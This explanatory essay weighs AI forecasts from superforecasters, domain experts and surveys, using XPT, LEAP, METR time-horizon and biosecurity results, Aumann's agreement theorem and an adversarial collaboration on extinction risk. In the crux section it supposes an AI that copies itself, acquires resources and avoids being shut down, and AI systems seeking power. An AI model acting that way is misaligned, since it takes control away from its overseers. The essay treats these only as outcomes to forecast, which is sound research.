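You can correct for much of this at the halfway point by counting the milestones that AI hasn't reached yet. If each group expected half of its successes in the first two years, the fast group gave each milestone a 25% chance of happening by then and the slow group gave it 10%. One success and nine non-events then give

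(0.25 ÷ 0.10) × (0.75 ÷ 0.90)⁹ ≈ 0.48

or about 2 to 1 in favour of the slow group. Each quiet year is weak evidence, but there can be a lot of it.

The Olympiad question clearly shows the bias. It asked for a year, so if no AI had won gold in July 2025, the question would still have been open when the institute published its scores that September, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their low figure. The three benchmark questions are less exposed to the bias because they asked for a score, which can turn out low as easily as high. Without the Olympiad question, the factor in the experts' favour falls from 65 to 17 if the questions are independent, and from 2.8 to 2.6 if they all reflect a single surprise. The timing bias therefore hardly changes the estimate of about 3, though it could badly distort a longer list of milestones.

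Some forecasts of fast AI progress have already proved wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had an outcome, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year. The site deliberately selects the most prominent predictions, so this one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often experts in general are right. But the misses do show that looking only at milestones AI reached early would give a misleading picture of the people who expected them.

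### Forecasts one year ahead

A later test covers people who expected very fast progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about how AI would develop by the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

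| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
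| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although some of the starting values were already out of date. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, so respondents who knew about it had a much smaller increase to predict. The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, partly because some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores.

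Forecasts of what would follow from those abilities were worse. OpenAI raised its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. They expected roughly three times as much public concern as there was. Revenue was almost double their forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many of them assumed revenue would at most triple, which even from the correct end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion would have led to only $19 billion.

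Nobody put the same questions to a matched group of superforecasters, so the survey can't show which group is more accurate. It does show that people who follow AI closely can predict benchmark scores a year ahead without generally overshooting. Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who gave a later date. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year are therefore little reason to give someone's long-range dates more weight.

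### AI in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups underestimated how soon AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought it would take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

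This doesn't favor either group. The experts knew virology, but this question required knowledge of language models, and they may have known no more about those than the generalists did. Someone choosing whom to trust on a question like this should look for people who know both the AI and the subject it is applied to.

The miss also changes how to read the experts' other forecasts. Their median forecast for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on this test. AI has now matched them, so anyone who still quotes 0.3% as these experts' view is leaving out a condition that they thought would multiply the risk by five.

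Superforecasters came out ahead when the question was what people could do with AI's help. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that are steps towards making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted:

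| Novices completing all three tasks | Superforecasters | Virologists | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. The virologists were the furthest off in both conditions, and none of them were among the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten of whom were superforecasters. With groups this small, the differences aren't statistically significant.

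The virologists overestimated how often novices would succeed both with and without AI, so their error doesn't show that they expected too much of AI in particular. The effect of AI is the difference between the two conditions. The virologists' median forecasts imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that they would double it. There was no measurable benefit, so it isn't clear that the superforecasters did better at predicting how much AI would help.

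These results differ from the XPT's because the two measure different things. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, but in this trial they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. The factor of 3 comes entirely from tests, so equal weights are still the better starting point for a question about what people will manage to do with AI.

### Eight-hour tasks

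The newest comparison uses time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator measures this. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

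In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. As with AGI, the superforecasters expected faster progress. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

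*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by 20 November, public models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon is much shorter, so this does not mean that AI had passed the eight-hour mark at 80%. In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about an eighth as long as the 50% horizon of a leading model. If that ratio still held in November, the 80% horizon would have been about 3.4 hours, and at the same doubling rate it would reach eight hours in spring 2027. Starting instead from the 3.1 hours in May gives about October 2026. Both estimates are crude, but they are earlier than both groups' medians. If either is roughly right, superforecasters and experts both underestimated the pace of progress again, and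 this time the experts underestimated it more.

METR's measurements are uncertain, though probably not by enough to matter here. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. At the current pace, a 55% change equals a little over two months of progress, which is too little to decide between 2028 and 2030.

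People with inside knowledge have found these numbers hard to forecast too. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the 24 she predicted. The tasks have changed, so this isn't a clean test, but her forecast looks more accurate than she thought in March. The uncertainty around the March estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, which was a good reason not to react strongly to it.

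Inside knowledge did not help much on a related question. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

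Time horizons are still test scores, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can check. Someone who predicted a late date for the automation of office work may therefore be right, even if AI's time horizon passes eight hours in 2027.

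The time-horizon question also affects how to use the factor of 3. In the XPT, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, so we can't tell from the results whether they did better because they knew more about AI or because they expected fast progress. On the eight-hour question, the superforecasters gave the earlier date, 2028, while the LEAP experts gave 2030. An onlooker should lean towards 2030 if the XPT experts' advantage came from knowledge of AI, and towards 2028 if it came from expecting fast progress. The LEAP experts are also different people, so the XPT experts' record may not apply to them. In this case the measurements since May are better evidence than either group's record, and they favour the earlier date.

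If the groups gave an outcome about the same probability, it can't help us decide which group to weigh more, however surprising it was. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. AI has since solved one, but the likelihood ratio between the groups is close to 1.

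### Accuracy now and risk by 2100

The institute compared XPT participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100 to see whether accuracy could show whom to believe about human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

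These results don't justify giving more weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI because of their tournament record, or to the experts' 3% because they predicted AI benchmarks more accurately. A person can be good at predicting test scores and have no special insight into whether humans would keep control of a very capable AI. Giving the experts 75% of the weight and the superforecasters 25% would produce an estimate of 2.3%, compared with 1.7% for an even average. The difference is small, but nothing in the results supports it.

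Short-run skill may still matter for long-run questions. The finding rests on only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and the groups' scores were close together, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. The evidence from the laboratory trial is similarly weak. The 15 people who predicted its results best gave a median chance of 0.18% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for everyone, but individual answers in both groups varied by far more than that difference. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is more informative.

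A single wrong prediction can still matter for a long-run forecast if the forecast depended on it. If someone put the risk from AI at 0.4% because they thought language models would never be able to do difficult mathematics, the Olympiad result removed their reason, whatever their overall accuracy. If they gave the same 0.4% because they expected governments to step in before AI became dangerous, the Olympiad result should hardly change their estimate.

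## What it means when discussion does not close the gap

Past accuracy doesn't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is the better forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had the two sides argue to see who would change their mind, and both times they stayed far apart. In theory, people who reason perfectly and start with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing like this.

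### Why perfect reasoners would agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, see different evidence and update on it without mistakes. He proved that if their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The intuition is that if someone with the same prior who reasons as well as you do has reached a different credence, they must have seen something you haven't, so each of you can learn from the other's credence.

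*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people would reach agreement, which Aumann had not done. The two people take turns announcing their credences, and each updates on what the other announces. If there are only finitely many things they could have learned, they reach the same credence after finitely many rounds.

Suppose an AI company will release a model on one of the first nine days of next month, all equally likely. Ana and Ben each want the probability that it will be day 3 or day 4. Ana has learned whether the release falls on days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben has learned whether it falls on days 1–4, on days 5–8 or on day 9. Each knows the ranges the other could have learned, but not which one the other did learn. The company has chosen day 1, so Ana knows the release is on days 1–3 and says 1 in 3, while Ben knows it is on days 1–4 and says 2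 in 4, or 50%. After hearing Ben's number, Ana again says 1 in 3. If she had known the release was on days 4–6, she would have inferred from Ben's 50% that it was on day 4 and gone to 100%. She didn't, so Ben rules out day 4 and also says 1 in 3.

Exchanging probabilities doesn't always bring out all the evidence. If two fair coins are tossed and two people each see a different one, both will say the probability that the coins match is 50%. They will stay at 50% after hearing each other's answer, because neither answer reveals what the person saw, even though together they know whether the coins match. A group that wants to pool its evidence has to exchange reasons too.

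Real groups rarely start from the same prior. In one version of the taxi example, the expert started at 20% and the forecasters at 4%, so their odds differed by a factor of six. If both learn a fact and agree that it is ten times as likely if the service will open as if it won't, the expert rises to 71% and the forecasters to 29%. The gap grows from 16 points to 42, even though they have the same new evidence and agree on its strength.

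People also have to report what they really believe and trust that others are doing the same. They have to pay full attention and work out what everything they hear implies, as Ben did when Ana merely repeated herself. If a gap remains after discussion, at least one of these conditions failed, but we can't tell from the gap which one it was.

### Four months of argument

The XPT's 169 participants worked from June to October 2022. More than half were superforecasters, since 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question. (Hadshar reports that count but swaps the total numbers of superforecasters and experts.) Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. Next, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with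 other experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups within teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Participants wrote more than five million words of reasons and discussion. Teammates voted on who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the shorter-run questions.

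These were the final medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

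The groups agreed about natural extinction, where the geological record gives a base rate, but disagreed where there was no such record and they had to rely on arguments. The agreement is some evidence against the idea that experts just handle tiny probabilities badly.

On extinction from AI, the superforecasters had started at 0.5% and the AI experts at 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also moved down, away from the experts. Karger doesn't put much weight on the narrowing, because news about AI safety during the tournament could explain it as well as persuasion could. Dropouts may also have affected it. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

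Karger and colleagues write that the continued disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been reasoning like the agents in Aumann's theorem, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would show the same pattern, so this evidence isn't decisive. But these participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which suggests the group was far from the common knowledge of each other's forecasts that Aumann's theorem requires.

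### What the participants blamed

Peter McCluskey is the worried superforecaster whose account of the tournament influenced Scott Alexander. In passages quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, McCluskey recalls noticing nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He also thought that 59 questions spread everyone's attention too thinly. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 each and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. One of his was how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

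McCluskey had one clear success, with the colleague who was puzzled about how an AI could understand causality. He referred this colleague to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the colleague began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the colleague had other similar doubts and never got round to describing them. He also admits that in 2022 he wasn't prepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people still considered it hype.

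He saw only a small part of the tournament. The tournament did include well-published AI researchers, so he may not have been on a team with them. He guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. More knowledge of machine learning might have reduced that half, but probably not the rest, since the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at only 1% even when asked to assume AGI by 2070.

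Sceptics had similar complaints. One wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their arguments. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A biology expert couldn't convince the superforecasters that engineered pathogens were a serious risk, partly because the tournament barred participants from sharing dangerous information. On AI, the same expert went along with everyone else's predictions, so that forecast added no new evidence.

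The format also made discussion harder. Teams communicated through written comments, and one participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details of the question by the time it came. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one typical exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

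All this makes the XPT a weak test of what discussion can do. It still provides some evidence, because the institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants, though those participants still depended on others to reply.

### A second attempt with 22 people

Morris says the institute had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together and, when it didn't, planned more tightly organised exchanges. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

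The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given very low forecasts of that risk in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so their forecasts aren't directly comparable with the XPT's.

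The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap, one of which was that people hadn't engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant had spent 31 hours, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

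The evidence better supported the explanation that the groups disagreed about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

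The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes also included a halving of the population and a severe drop in well-being, so the groups may have come closer partly because the question was broader. The similar forecasts therefore don't show that the groups disagree only about timing.

The study also found support for the explanation that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to many large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting and wanted to see real demonstrations of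 dangerous abilities. Karger acknowledges that worldviews are much harder to measure than forecasts, so this conclusion rests mostly on what people wrote to each other. It fits the later results from LEAP, where superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over a year full of new results, although that question wasn't about extinction.

The remaining explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, waiting a few years would largely settle the argument. The researchers asked participants to suggest cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, and to say how each possible answer would change their forecasts.

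### How much a crux can settle

A question is useless as a crux if neither answer would change anyone's mind. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code for the project, someone called Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not that happened.

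Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who is at 25%. This person gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The event might be a breakthrough in making AI safe. The two possible forecasts have to average out to the current one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Learning the answer to the crux would move this person's forecast by 7.5 points on average, but would remove only a small part of their uncertainty about the catastrophe. By their own estimate, their expected Brier score would fall from 0.188 to 0.179. An oracle who told them whether the catastrophe would happen would bring it down to 0, so the crux provides about 5% of the improvement the oracle would.

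The corresponding sceptic starts at 1% and gives a 20% chance to a different sort of event, one that would be bad news, perhaps a demonstration that an AI will seek power in harmful ways. The sceptic's forecast would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The rise would more than triple the forecast but leave it far below the concerned participant's. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle, by the researchers' measure.

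A question can be informative to both people without bringing them closer together. Suppose the two examples were about the same event. The gap is now 24 points. If the event happened it would shrink to 2.8 points, and if it didn't it would grow to 29.3. The expected gap is

0.20 × 2.8 + 0.80 × 29.3 = 24

which is no improvement. People who reason consistently can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, because if they did they would already have moved. So if two people give a crux the same probability, they can't expect it to narrow the gap between them. It can do that only if they disagree about how likely it is, so that one of them is in for a bigger surprise than the other.

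The best crux that the groups shared was of this kind: whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. A hypothetical concerned participant might start at 25%, give the crux a 20% chance, and move to 33% if it happened and 23% if it didn't. If we take the midpoint of their two probabilities for the crux, the gap has a 10.5% chance of growing from 24.9 points to 32 and an 89.5% chance of shrinking to 22.9, so the expected gap is 23.9, one point smaller. The study found a similar result for the median pair, whose gap was expected to fall from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5%.

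A much better crux would be hard to find. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and give an event a 1% chance can't consistently plan to go above 10% if it happens, because 1% of 10% is already 0.1%. The groups also tended to be unsure about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can make AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities take up much of the public debate, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

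The 5% figure may be too pessimistic. It applies to one question at a time, and several surprises in the same direction could move people much further. Participants may also be bad at predicting how they would react, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can forecast their own changes of mind. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their views by 2030, which suggests that people expect to be moved by things they can't yet name.

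### What an onlooker should take from the gap

Once two groups have laid out their evidence, anyone who reads the exchange has most of it too. Their forecasts then mostly repeat what the reader already knows, so they deserve a low weight in the calculation for overlapping evidence. The groups still disagree because they started from different views and trust theoretical arguments to different degrees. A reader who learns that, after eight weeks, the concerned group is still at 20% and the sceptics are at 0.12% has learned little new about AI.

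The gap is still a reason for onlookers to widen the range of answers they take seriously. If capable people can study the same arguments and end up with forecasts that differ by a factor of about 170, an onlooker's own forecast probably also depends heavily on where they started. Someone who was sure that if AI ever displaced humans as the main force in the world, it would do so between 2040 and 2080, should now allow for much later dates as well.

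When discussion leaves two groups with different probabilities, decision-makers can check whether their decision would be the same under either forecast. Karger recommends this for the XPT's numbers. A safety project that is worth funding if the risk is above 0.1% is worth funding under either group's final forecast. Whether to fund a project that is worthwhile only above 5% depends on which group is right, and averaging the two forecasts to get 10% would hide that. Sometimes the disagreement matters less than it seems. When XPT participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce various existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

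One objection is that neither exchange was thorough enough to show that participants had exhausted the evidence. This is mostly right for the XPT, where many people dropped out or barely took part. Karger replies that critics can always ask for more hours, and sees no sign that the 22 people in the second project would have agreed after a thousand hours. That is a fair answer about time, but the choice of participants is a bigger problem. The sceptics were people whose forecasts were still very low after four months of the XPT, so they were unusually hard to persuade. A typical AI researcher and a typical superforecaster might converge more. The second project is therefore good evidence that some disagreements about AI survive careful discussion, but weak evidence that most do.

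When the two sides have not discussed their disagreement, an onlooker should be willing to update a long way, because each forecast may be based on separate evidence. If a researcher gives a new training method a 30% chance of working and a group of forecasters gives it 5%, the researcher may have seen a result that the forecasters haven't. But the two sides might only be using different definitions, so it is worth asking them for their reasons first. The biology expert's disagreement with the superforecasters counts as undiscussed even after four months on the same platform, because the expert was not free to share the evidence behind it.

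## Working out experts' reasoning from what they publish

Few researchers have time to explain a forecast to a stranger, but experts publish models, survey answers, comments, and posts about why they changed their minds. Readers can often use these to work out why an expert made a particular forecast.

### What reasons add to a number

Suppose you think there's a 20% chance that some AI company will hand all its programming over to AI by the end of next year. You started from a prior of 10% and raised it because METR's time horizons have been growing quickly. A researcher with the same prior says 40%. How you should update depends on how they reached that number.

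- If the researcher used the same trend and also ran an experiment you haven't heard of, they have all your evidence and more. You should go to 40%.
- If they never looked at the trend and relied on the experiment alone, your evidence and theirs are separate. The rule for separate evidence gives odds of 1/4 × 2/3 ÷ 1/9 = 1.5, or 60%.
- If they used only the trend and thought it was stronger evidence than you did, you have learned no new fact about AI. You should end up somewhere between 20% and 40%, depending on which of you is better at reading such trends.

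The researcher's number is 40% in all three cases, and one sentence of explanation would tell you which case you are in. The things experts publish differ in how much of this they reveal. From most to least revealing, they are roughly:

| Output | What you can learn from it | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with stated parameters | How the forecast changes if an input changes | Judgement added after the calculation |
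| Rationale | The evidence and base rate the person used | Which of several reasons mattered most |
| Answers to linked questions | The step at which two people part ways | Why they part ways there |
| Announced change of mind | Which new evidence moved the person, and how far | Why they started where they did |
| Bare date | Roughly where the person stands | Everything else |

The order isn't strict. A change of mind that names an exact mistake can be more useful than a long model with arbitrary inputs.

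### Solving backwards from linked forecasts

The XPT asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and also for that chance on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 1%. For any one consistent person, the answers to these questions obey

chance of extinction = (chance of AGI by 2070 × chance of extinction if it arrives) + (chance of no AGI by 2070 × chance of extinction without it)

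If we assume no risk without AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' medians give a 38% chance of AGI by then (0.38 ÷ 1). Any risk without AGI by 2070 lowers that chance. For example, a risk of 0.1% lowers it to 31%.

Doubt that AGI would arrive explains only part of why the superforecasters gave a lower risk of extinction than the experts. If the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, they would have raised their forecast only to 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. And the experts' 3% already includes whatever doubt they had about AGI. If the experts gave AGI a 75% chance by 2070 and saw no risk without it, their risk given AGI would be 4%. The eightfold gap between the groups would then be a factor of two from how likely they thought AGI was, times a factor of four from how dangerous they thought it would be. So someone confident that AGI is coming can't dismiss the superforecasters'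 forecast for that reason alone.

The 38% isn't a reliable estimate of what superforecasters thought about AGI, though. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2070. "Advanced AI" and AGI had different definitions, which may explain part of the conflict. But group medians can also conflict when every member of the group is perfectly consistent. Here are three imaginary forecasters who see no risk without AGI:

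| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if AGI arrives | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First forecaster | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 60% | 1% | 0.4% |

Solving backwards from the last two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI, but the median forecaster gave 60%. Solving for each person separately and then taking the median avoids this mismatch, but it is possible only if the organisers publish individual answers. If they publish only medians, it is better to draw only rough conclusions. For example, we can still conclude that doubt about AGI can't explain the whole gap, because that only requires comparing 1% with 3%.

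### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Individual answers can be used to measure how much of a disagreement comes from each step. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured this for forecasts of the US economy, using a survey of academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents forecast growth and employment both overall and under each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030), and gave a probability for each scenario. Their answers showed both how much progress they expected and what they thought it would do to the economy.

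To see how such a split works, imagine four economists who all expect growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. They disagree about how likely rapid progress is, and about whether it would bring growth of 3% or 7%. Their overall growth forecasts are:

| Chance of rapid progress | If it would bring 3% growth | If it would bring 7% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

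Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how far such forecasts spread. These four have a mean of 2.9% and a variance of 0.49. If the forecasters agreed on a 30% chance of rapid progress but kept their views on growth, the variance would fall to 0.36. If they agreed that rapid progress would bring 5% growth but kept their own probabilities, it would fall to 0.09. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what AI would do to the economy. These two variances add up to 0.45, and the remaining 0.04 arises because each disagreement magnifies the other.

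Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between the groups.

Economists' growth forecasts can be mistaken for doubt about AI progress if the two aren't separated. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which is above most official forecasts but not unusual. The average economist also gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected growth of only 3.5%, which has a precedent in the years after the Second World War. They cited slow adoption, demographic trends, infrastructure shortages and the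 history of earlier technologies. A new benchmark record therefore gives such an economist little reason to expect more growth, and their growth forecast is equally weak evidence about when AI will reach a milestone.

The calculation may assign too much of the disagreement to economic effects, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 while some of the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI in 2040 if one expects progress to level off after 2030 and the other doesn't. The calculation would count this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economic effects.

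### Reading rationales

LEAP's panelists have written more than 600,000 words of rationales, which show that people who give similar numbers can have opposite reasons. In the wave of November and December 2025, panelists forecast how much the leading AI companies would be worth per employee. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes two explanations they gave for high valuations and the rapid building of data centres. Some saw a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If AI shares fell by half, the first group would see that as confirmation and the second would have a reason to reconsider, but someone who knew only their numbers couldn't predict either reaction.

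Rationales also show when a forecaster was missing a fact. In the AI Digest survey, some people who gave low forecasts for the software test SWE-bench Verified reasoned from a starting score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72%. Epoch AI explains that the organisers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened. You can correct for this error by estimating what the person would have forecast with the right figure. Other errors are a reason to ignore a forecast altogether. For example, some respondents predicted scores above 1.82 on the machine-learning test RE-Bench, although the survey's own information gave 1.82 as the highest possible average.

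You can also use rationales to test a theory about why a group was wrong. Respondents badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, possibly because they misread "annualized revenue" as the total for the year. Epoch AI checked the 33 rationales for that question. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. This is weak evidence that most respondents understood the question, partly because few of the 421 people who took the survey explained their answers, and those who did may have read the question more carefully than the rest.

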